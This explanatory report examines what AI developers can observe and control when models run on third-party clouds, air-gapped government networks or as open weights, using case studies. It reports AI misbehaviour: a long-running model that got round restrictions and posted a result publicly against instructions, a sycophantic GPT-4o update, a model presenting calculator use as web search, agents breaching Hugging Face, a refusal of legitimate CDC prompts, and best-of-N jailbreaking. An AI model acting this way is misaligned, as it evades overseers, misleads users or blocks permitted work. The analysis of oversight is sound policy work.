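# What AI developers can and cannot see of self-hosted, on-premises and air-gapped models

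## What does a developer see of a model in use, and what changes when someone else hosts it?

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a usable copy can run it. The organisation that trained the model, its developer, often runs it too and gives people access over the internet. Many models also run on a cloud company's machines, in a data centre under one state's control, on a customer's own hardware, or on a network with no outside connection. The host is whoever runs the computers the model runs on. The customer is the organisation that puts the model to use (the "deployer" in EU law).

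A developer that hosts its own model collects a record of how people use it and where it goes wrong. Developers who release AI in stages rely on that record, because the case for doing so assumes that they learn something from each release that they can use in the next. When someone else hosts the model, some or all of the record is held by someone other than the developer.

A social services office might use a model to summarise long case files, and one summary might read well but leave out a court order that is still in force. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes such faults as silent failures, in which the system stays available and returns technically valid answers without a software error, but still harms the people who depend on it.

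Suppose the office uses the developer's own service. The caseworker who knows the file, or a colleague who later comes across the court order, could notice the omission. The developer's servers may hold both the file and the faulty summary, but its automated checks are designed mainly to detect abuse, so someone has to report the omission by pressing a thumbs-down button or asking the office's IT staff to write to the developer. The developer can then act quickly. With the office's agreement, an engineer can study the exchange, reproduce the omission, test whether other long files cause it, and correct the model for every customer.

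If the same model runs on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to the vendor, the same caseworker is about as likely to notice the same omission. Her complaint goes to the office's own IT staff, who may have a complete log and find the exchange in a minute. The developer hears of it only if somebody writes an account and gets permission to send it out. The case file probably cannot leave the building, so the engineer works from a description. Someone then has to bring the corrected version into the network, and the office installs it on its own schedule. In the meantime, another agency that runs the same version gets no warning.

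### Channels and powers

A developer can learn of trouble through five channels. The fullest is the text of users' prompts and the model's outputs. Abuse-monitoring flags are narrower. A classifier, a program that scores text for kinds of harm, marks an exchange as suspect, and a person may then review it. Users can also send ratings and complaints, usually through a button in the product. Usage counts record how much traffic there is and which accounts it comes from, but not its content. Last, someone can send an incident report, which describes a failure or harm, to a person who can act on it. This channel depends on someone being willing to write the report, but it is the only one that needs no technical connection.

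Retention periods indicate how much past data a hosting developer can review. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps flagged chats from its consumer products for up to two years, the classifier scores on them for up to seven, and the data attached to a rating or bug report for five. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of business traffic for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI keeps these logs to enforce its usage policies rather than to find bad summaries.

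Knowing about a failure helps little if the developer can't respond to it. A developer that hosts its model can change the model, add a filter that blocks certain requests or answers, suspend an account, or withdraw the model altogether. It can do each of these on its own machines, without anyone's consent.

### From the consumer app to open weights

The developer sees most in its own consumer app, where it deals with users directly. With its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, there is already a customer between the developer and the user. Staff at the social services office complain to the office or to the firm that built the casework tool, and the developer learns only what those organisations choose to pass on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that API providers can monitor usage but have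 a limited view of what the model is used for downstream. A log may contain the faulty summary without showing that a judge was about to read it.

Some API customers keep their text out of the developer's view through zero data retention, which OpenAI grants on application. OpenAI then does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, except for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it retains for manual review. It still has usage statistics and billing data. OpenAI also requires customers to adopt one of its modified retention arrangements before they can store data in a region outside the United States, so a firm in Japan or Australia that wants local storage has to give up ordinary abuse logging.

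Automated checks still run on each request, but they can miss attacks spread across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, each of which looks minor alone, in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models since June 2026. Some eligible customers can keep zero retention for internal business applications for now, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

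With a third-party cloud, the developer hands over a copy of the model and another company runs it. AWS copies the software into accounts that its staff operate and the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to logs, prompts or completions, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Similarly, Microsoft does not make prompts and outputs from the OpenAI models it hosts available to OpenAI, and Microsoft's systems and employees also do the abuse monitoring. AWS does reserve the right to compile classifier metrics and share them with developers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

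These terms can change within months. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted to use that model on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, had to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. By November, AWS had made this a legacy setting with no effect. AWS's *Data retention* now says that AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days, that its own staff may review it, and that Anthropic receives none of it. Anthropic still imposes human review as a condition, but any review is now done by AWS staff.

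A sovereign cloud is a cloud service under one state's legal and operational control, often run by a local operator. There is little public evidence about what developers receive from these services. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated detection by the host under a "zero operator access" model, with limited exceptions, and states that services may differ by region.

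A self-hosted model runs on computers that the customer owns or controls, and an on-premises model runs on such computers at the customer's own site. Some of these systems are connected to the vendor and others are not. A connection makes automatic reports and remote updates possible, though the customer may not allow them. Google sells both kinds, according to Vithal Shirodkar, the executive in charge of the product. It advertises its air-gapped version as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Early adopters of its Gemini models on these systems include several Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*.

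Developers see least of how people use open-weight models, which anyone may download, usually under a licence. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) observes that people can use and modify these models without oversight by the original developer. The developer may not even know that a user exists, whereas the vendor of an air-gapped deployment at least knows who the customer is. Tse and colleagues add that the developer of an open-weight model cannot trace misuse to its source or take back the release.

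The table shows what the developer can normally see and do under each arrangement. "Partly" means the developer gets only some of the information, or needs another party's help to act.

| Arrangement | Prompts and outputs | Abuse flags | Ratings and complaints | Usage counts | Incident reports | Change model | Add filter | Suspend account | Withdraw model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
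| Consumer app | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Developer's API | Kept | Kept | Partly | Kept | Partly | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| API, no data retention | Lost | Partly | Partly | Kept | Partly | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Third-party cloud | Lost | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Sovereign cloud | Lost | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
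| Connected on-premises | Lost | Lost | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Air-gapped | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Partly | Partly | Partly | Lost | Partly |
| Open weights | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Partly | Partly | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The upper rows rely mostly on the companies' own documentation, which describes their policies but can rarely be checked by outsiders. The two on-premises rows are largely inferred from where the computers are and whether they connect to an outside network, and a contract could change several cells. The sovereign-cloud row repeats the one above it because we lack evidence to distinguish them, but a strict local operator could change any "partly" to "lost".

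In the third row, the developer can no longer see prompts and outputs, though it still hosts the model and has every power to act. Much of the loss of visibility that people associate with secret government networks therefore starts with an ordinary business contract. The developer loses its powers to act later and less completely. Even on an air-gapped network, it can send a new version for the customer to install, and a contract can require the customer to delete the model when the term ends, though nobody outside can confirm the deletion. With open weights, a new version reaches only those who choose to adopt it.

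### Hidden from the developer, or unseen by anyone

A customer may be able to see how a model is used even when its developer cannot. An air-gapped customer, for example, may log every prompt and employ staff to read the logs. The customer then holds a record that it could in principle share with the developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI both plan arrangements in which a business customer would know more than the developer about how the model was used. Under the scheme Anthropic announced in September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send their flags to the customer, with no review by Anthropic employees required. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes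 a planned equivalent in which the customer would get the full alert and OpenAI would get only its category and severity.

In other cases no record exists, so nothing can be recovered even if the contract or the law requires it. A customer can turn off retention at the cloud company and keep no logs of its own, and someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop may never save any prompts or outputs.

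A developer can also have a record of a problem without learning from it, as with the faulty case summary in its own service until the caseworker spoke up. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring concentrates on the model's inputs and outputs, and that no source in their review covered a whole production system. Yet some harms become visible only in what they call the application and business layer, the workflow in which people use what the model produces. The customer works in this layer, but the review gives reason to doubt that customers monitor it well, since only nine of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool evaluated it in live production. The air-gapped office may therefore be better placed than the developer to notice the missing court order, but may still overlook it.

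The ability to act on how a model is used is separate from the ability to see that use. A developer can sometimes act on what it cannot read. Microsoft, as a host, may restrict a customer's access on the basis of automated review alone, with no stored prompts and no human reader, though it has warned that detection without human review "may be less accurate". A developer may also read in a newspaper exactly what someone did with its open-weight model and have no means of stopping others from doing the same.

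### Why customers choose these settings

Some customers, such as intelligence services, cannot send their files to an outside company, however good its security is. Banks and law firms have a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on its new scheme, including firms whose rules restrict who may read privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Many wanted abuse monitoring and accepted that a person should check the flags, but said that person had to be one of their own staff, already trained and cleared.

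Privacy law and contracts also give organisations reasons to run models locally. A company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify all its customers and amend their agreements. Organisations with health or financial records have made promises to the people concerned, and they must keep those promises even if a developer wants to learn from how its model is used. Another reason to run models locally, according to Tse and colleagues, is that some places have no reliable internet connection.

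Customers who want continuity of service or independence from a foreign supplier object to the developer's powers themselves, so these aims are harder to reconcile with a developer's view of safety. Anyone who can suspend an account for misuse can also suspend it by mistake, in a commercial dispute or on a government's orders. A ministry that runs its benefits system on a model in another country has to take that risk into account. Anthropic reserves the right to modify or withdraw its temporary zero-retention arrangement. OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention on particular models for particular customers, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Both clauses are reasonable from the developer's side, but they also give a hospital or a defence ministry a reason to want a copy of the model that nobody else can reach.

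## Which published safety lessons depended on the developer hosting the model?

Some developers say they make their models safer by releasing them in stages, and a ministry that keeps a model on its own network also leaves that process. OpenAI calls the process iterative deployment and has argued for it at least three times since 2022. The latest version of the argument explicitly makes monitoring a condition.

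### The argument and its premises

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) looks back on two years of giving outside programmers access to GPT-3, an early large language model, through the company's API. OpenAI began with a private beta, tried new uses with a few customers, reviewed what customers were building and capped their usage. It wanted to learn about misuse while use was still limited and apply the lessons before a larger launch.

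OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains the theory behind this practice. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive in a sudden jump. It therefore treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and concludes that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI also argues that staged release gives society time to adapt and lets people have the benefits, an argument that applies regardless of who hosts the model.

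OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) sets a stricter requirement. OpenAI argues that a developer has to combine testing with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier version, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

Taken together, the three statements rest on five premises:

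1. Failures that testing missed show up when people use the model.
2. The developer observes those failures.
3. The developer can find their cause.
4. A fix reaches the copies that people are running.
5. What the developer learns from one model holds for the next.

Failures appear in use wherever the model runs, but the developer doesn't see those of an air-gapped copy. The developer also has more trouble finding the cause without the customer's prompts, documents and changes to the model, though it still has its own copy and the training records.

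Fixes reach self-hosted copies late, and may never reach copies of open-weight models. Hosting has little to do with whether lessons hold for the next model, but a developer that learns only from hosted customers also has to assume that the uses it can't see resemble the ones it can.

If the developer corrects a fault it found among hosted customers, the ministry still gets the correction with its next installation. Self-hosting customers can benefit from lessons from other people's data, as long as enough other people still provide data and the self-hosting customers' own failures are of a common kind.

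### Misuse, which the people responsible won't report

When OpenAI prepared for GPT-3, its own research and that of outside experts led it to worry mainly about influence operations, in which someone spreads misleading political content in bulk. With Codex, its model for writing software, it worried about malware. By March 2022 it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

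As an early safeguard, OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs, because people in past influence operations had written long texts by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, could be the greater risk.

The evidence came from traffic on OpenAI's own servers and from its reviews of what customers were building. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the lessons are most relevant to developers who, like OpenAI, provide models through an API, although it expects some of the discussion to help developers who build their own applications or are considering an open release.

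If customers had run GPT-3 themselves, people would still have received the medical spam, and email providers would have blocked some of it. But the recipients and providers would not necessarily have known that a model wrote it, or which one, and a customer sending spam would have had no reason to tell OpenAI. Private role-play might have left no public trace. The finding about output length would have been even harder to reach, because OpenAI needed to both enforce the limit and count violations.

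OpenAI published no breakdown of the hundreds of cases, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the misuse was unexpected. But its detection system at first focused on the risks the company had anticipated, which would have made it more likely to miss others. OpenAI found so many of them anyway that the general lesson is fairly credible. The company also applied the lesson to later models, building classifiers for content such as hate speech and self-harm and using them to filter the training data.

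Account monitoring mattered even more in a case that Anthropic made public in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September the company detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using its software agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the operational work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company had expected AI to become capable of this, but not so quickly.

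Anthropic detected the operation after sustained activity on the accounts. Over the next ten days, its investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. The company then improved its classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect such operations earlier.

If the group had run a model on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to watch or ban. Some targets might have noticed an intruder, but the traces on their networks might not show whether a person or a model chose each step. Better reporting by customers wouldn't have helped either, because the customer was the attacker.

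A developer that watches accounts continuously can also see whether a single case is the start of a trend. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It rated 33 per cent of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first half of that year and 56 per cent in the second, though it concedes that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic used the findings to update its classifiers. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the way of working the company had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of actor it investigated.

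These figures cover only people who chose a monitored service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in its commentary *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated actors may deliberately use open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. Anthropic accepts that it sees only how Claude is used, but thinks the espionage case probably reflects how such groups use other leading models too.

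### Faults, which users may notice

People who get bad answers have more reason to complain than people who misuse a model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT app, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of the pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the favourable results,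 despite the testers' unease.

User ratings had helped cause the sycophancy. The update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Ratings were also among the measures in the A/B test, so the same kind of feedback made the flattering version look like an improvement.

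OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. By Wednesday the software developer Simon Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists about the fault, which he called "a big story".

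If customers had hosted this model, OpenAI would probably still have learned of the problem, because anyone who reads the answers can see flattery. But it would have learned later, through complaints and the press, and from a narrower range of uses. A company that uses a model to sort invoices may never notice that it encourages rash decisions. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. It could learn this only by seeing what a wide range of people used ChatGPT for, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

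Finding the cause would have depended much less on hosting, since OpenAI had its own training records. Undoing the damage would have been slower if customers had hosted the model themselves, because each would have had to reinstall the old version. But OpenAI's hosting also spread the fault to ChatGPT's users within two days. A self-hosting organisation that tests each update before installing it might have avoided the sycophantic version.

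In the case that OpenAI published in July 2026, the company was developer, host and customer at once. A limited number of its staff were using a model that it had trained to work alone for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, whereas earlier models had gone back to the user. It once posted a result on a public site, following the rules of a public benchmark, although its instructions were to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen and used the result.

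The existing tests had missed this behaviour, and checks on single requests might have missed it too, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. To detect it, OpenAI needed records of whole sessions and, in one case, the model's written reasoning, which included an explicit statement that it was getting round a safeguard.

OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep track of instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a session as it develops and can stop it. Its engineers then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Based on these results, it restored limited access. No one outside OpenAI has published a confirmation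 of the results, and OpenAI notes that a replayed session may not produce the same behaviour twice.

OpenAI could have learned this lesson even if customers had hosted the model, because the first users were its own employees. A developer that sold only to air-gapped customers could also use its model in-house first and learn in the same way. But it would learn mostly how the model behaves in an AI company's work, such as programming and research, and little about how it handles benefit claims or military logistics. If an air-gapped model first misbehaved inside a ministry, only the ministry could reconstruct its sequence of actions.

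### Lessons that came from elsewhere

Developers also learn from people who cannot see their traffic, including expert testers and victims. The expert testers who disliked the GPT-4o update were more accurate than OpenAI's A/B test, and they needed no customer data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

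Public data can replace some of what a host sees. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators had offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll removed the final answer from about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models write replacements. Another model graded the replacements for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. The resulting predictions of how often each behaviour occurs were typically within a factor of about three of the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

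The old conversations also revealed a fault specific to one new model, GPT-5.1, which had learned to use its web search tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. It did this about as often on WildChat as in actual use. A developer whose customers all host their own copies could run the same kind of test before each release, since the test requires only the model and the public conversations.

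WildChat worked much less well for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out many steps. Errors for the six kinds of behaviour most closely connected to such tasks were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll also needed OpenAI's private traffic to find out how good the public substitute was, so the check was possible only because someone hosted the model.

OpenAI runs its own version of this test on recent hosted conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the average estimate was off by a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own data and 2.44 with the public WildChat dataset, so hosting gave OpenAI a useful but modest advantage for ordinary conversation. To test a new coding agent, OpenAI used 120,000 sessions by its own employees, another example of how much a developer can learn in-house.

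Misuse of a self-hosted model has also come to light through another company's servers. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that were editing code for a tool to monitor social media. The code most often specified Llama 3.1, an open-weight model made by Meta, for the analysis, and was set up to run it through software for local use. OpenAI could ban the accounts, but it couldn't see whether or where anyone had deployed the tool. It found out about the tool only because the operators used ChatGPT to edit the code. If they had used a local model for that as well, they might have left no evidence on any developer's servers.

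According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, an open letter that many technology companies signed in July 2026 asserts that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. The claim has some force, since anyone with a copy can look for faults without the developer's permission. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants mandatory testing before release to settle such questions case by case. Testing a copy can show what a model is capable of, but not how other copies are being used, such as by a spy agency or by millions of people who have started asking for personal advice.

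### Doubts about learning from use at all

Some critics doubt that iterative deployment will keep working, even where the developer sees everything. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts it for current models, with proper precautions, but objects to the assumption that progress will stay smooth. A new model may differ so much from the last that existing safety methods stop working. He thinks this is likely to happen just as failures become more dangerous, because greater capability would cause both. A developer made confident by earlier releases would then respond too late. He thinks iterative deployment can work well only if developers use it partly to decide when to stop.

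In the past two years, developers have sometimes had information and failed to act on it. Before the Hugging Face breach, an internal team at OpenAI noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI later commissioned an analysis from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the earlier warnings were outside their brief.

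A developer can also fail to monitor a model that it hosts. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

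In its 2025 statement, OpenAI partly conceded the worry about sudden jumps, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It has since produced some evidence that lessons carry over, at least between closely related models. Using conversations with earlier models, it predicted how often new models in its GPT-5 series would show various kinds of undesirable behaviour, and registered the predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance. Across the series, half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate it later observed. But the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages, and the step between successive models in one series is not the kind of jump Mowshowitz has in mind.

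OpenAI paused the long-running model, which it can cite in response to his demand that developers know when to stop. But the ignored alerts show that it didn't always know when to stop.

This disagreement affects which losses from self-hosting matter most. If progress is smooth, logs from today's model are a good guide to tomorrow's, and losing them is a serious loss for the developer. If Mowshowitz is right, the logs are less useful than OpenAI supposes, and the ability to stop a model matters more. He defends the staged release of GPT-2 because OpenAI could test its fears "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". For the same reason, he thinks a developer can responsibly release closed models more aggressively than open ones. With open weights and air-gapped copies, the developer loses most of its ability to stop a model.

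### The lessons and their signals

The table lists each lesson with the signal it needed. The last column is a judgement about what would have happened, and it is least certain for GPT-3 because OpenAI published so little about the individual cases. The findings in the last two rows did not depend on the model's own developer watching hosted traffic.

| Lesson | Signal that it needed | What the developer would have learned if customers had hosted the model |
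|---|---|---|
| Misuse of GPT-3 differed from what OpenAI had feared (2022) | Prompts and outputs, abuse flags and reviews of customers' uses | Little: some spam would have surfaced, but without a link to GPT-3 |
| An update made GPT-4o sycophantic (2025) | Ratings, complaints and early usage | Most of it, but later, and with a much slower return to the old version |
| A state-linked group had Claude do most of the work of an espionage campaign (2025) | Account activity over time and abuse flags | Almost nothing, unless a victim recognised the work of a model |
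| A long-running model worked around restrictions (2026) | Complete records of sessions, including the model's reasoning | The same, if its own staff used the model first; otherwise only what a customer chose to share |
| GPT-5.1 used web search as a calculator | Replayed conversations, public or private | Probably the same, from public conversations |
| Someone wrote code for a surveillance tool that ran on a local copy of Llama (2025) | Another developer's logs | This model was already self-hosted; the evidence surfaced by luck |

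## What could Anthropic see of Claude on classified US networks?

Developers rarely say publicly what they can see of a model on a government's classified systems. Anthropic did so in 2026 because it was suing the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025), and its case rested partly on how little it could see or control on those systems. The fullest account is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

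The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the Department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Around the same time, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department. Anthropic's Dario Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". The Department issued the designation in early March under two separate statutes. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts and won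 only in California.

### What reached Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since November 2024, at first through the data-analysis company Palantir, according to Lin's March ruling in the same case (*anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*). In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a group of models made for national security users, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

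Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a policy that prohibits certain uses. Whatever Anthropic trains into Claude Gov is stored in the weights, so it is also present on the Department's systems. The other two protections are much weaker there.

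Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's behaviour. The order does not specify who, if anyone, reads the scores. Even if Anthropic could read them, they would reveal little about ordinary faults, since a harmless prompt can still get a badly mistaken answer. Anthropic would need the text to find such faults, and it cannot view the Department's prompts.

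The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited the two uses in dispute. The Northern District of California describes the policy as a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The company also cannot directly see how the Department uses the model. If officials had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone involved had told the company or the press.

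Claude Gov therefore resembles an air-gapped deployment more than an ordinary third-party cloud deployment, even though cloud companies help to provide it. Anthropic may still be able to estimate from its partners' payments how much the Department uses Claude, but the order's technical description does not cover billing.

Nearly all of that description comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He had an interest in describing the company's access as slight, because less access would mean less ability to interfere. The order cites no independent inspection of the systems. His account still deserves more weight than an ordinary company statement, because the government controls access to those systems and had strong reasons to contradict him, yet offered no evidence that he was wrong. Its lawyers even relied on his account of the Department's testing.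 Lin used the declaration as background because the Department's own file contained nothing about how the technology worked, but she wrote that her conclusion did not depend on the declaration.

### A fix means a new model

According to Ramasamy, deployed Claude models do not change or degrade on their own, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut them down. Anthropic's role in a deployment ends once it has supplied the model to the Department or to a main contractor.

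Anthropic also cannot patch a deployed model the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Department each test the new model before the Department approves it for operational use. The evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with that of other models and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

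When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI changed the model's instructions within hours and restored the previous version in about a day. Anthropic could not have done either by itself if Claude Gov had developed a similar fault. Someone inside would have had to report the fault, and Anthropic would then have had to train a replacement and wait for other people to approve it. In the meantime, the Department could presumably have warned its users or taken Claude off the affected task, so a dangerous fault would not necessarily have kept causing damage. But that decision would have been the Department's, and it would have had to recognise the fault first.

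The arrangement also protects the Department, which knows that its analysts are still using the model it approved. Users of a consumer app cannot be sure that their model has not changed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Department's risk assessment, had warned of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic cannot cause this drift in a model it cannot reach. Results can still get worse if the work changes, for example when analysts start giving the model a type of report that nobody tested it on. The analysts would be best placed to notice this.

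The Department's evaluators can write test prompts based on classified work, which gives them one advantage over Anthropic. But their tests will miss some behaviour, and after release only the Department or its contractors could watch for it on the Department's systems.

### Praise, requests and a question that backfired

Anthropic did receive some feedback. It responded to comments and requests that the Department made during its evaluations. These may have been detailed and useful, but none is public. The two sides also talked at a senior level, with Amodei and Michael exchanging emails and draft contract terms from December 2025 to March 2026. Even after the designation, according to the order, Anthropic stayed in frequent contact with several agencies about how best to use Mythos, a newer model. A developer can learn what its customers want from such conversations, but is unlikely to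 discover faults that the customers haven't noticed.

Ramasamy stated that, apart from the argument over restrictions, Anthropic "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on 24 February, shortly before he threatened to designate the company. The praise suggests that officials found the model useful, but it doesn't show that the model made few mistakes, because an analyst who didn't notice that a summary left out an important fact would also have been pleased with it. A specific complaint would have been more useful than this praise to a developer trying to make its next model safer.

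Anthropic did get a specific complaint, or something close to one, from a civilian agency. In 2025 a general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic has not said publicly which prompts these were. A public health agency has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and a model trained to be cautious with the public might well refuse such questions. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government so that the CDC could use the model in a way that suited its mission. The Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the solution.

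The feedback loop worked in this case. The episode also shows that Ramasamy's remark about positive feedback must be incomplete, because an agency has a problem to report when the model refuses its prompts.

The CDC case is more like Claude Gov than it looks, however. The order doesn't explain how Anthropic learned of the CDC's trouble, and the involvement of partners suggests that Anthropic may not have hosted the model there either. Refusals are also the easiest fault to notice, so a user of Claude Gov would notice one just as quickly, and the Department could pass the complaint on. The main difference is how much detail the complaint could include. CDC staff could probably show an engineer the prompts that had failed, while an officer whose prompt described a secret operation could report at most that the model had refused a certain kind of request.

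The Department held Anthropic's attempts to learn more about military use against the company. According to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a firm that supplied the Department with operational software. Michael's risk assessment listed this questioning as the last step in Anthropic's change from a contract problem to a national security threat. Lin observed that the Department's file did not show what worried the executive, which could have been the morality or legality of the operation, or whether Claude could do the job. If it was whether Claude could do the job, the executive was asking what any developer has to ask to learn from use. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation.

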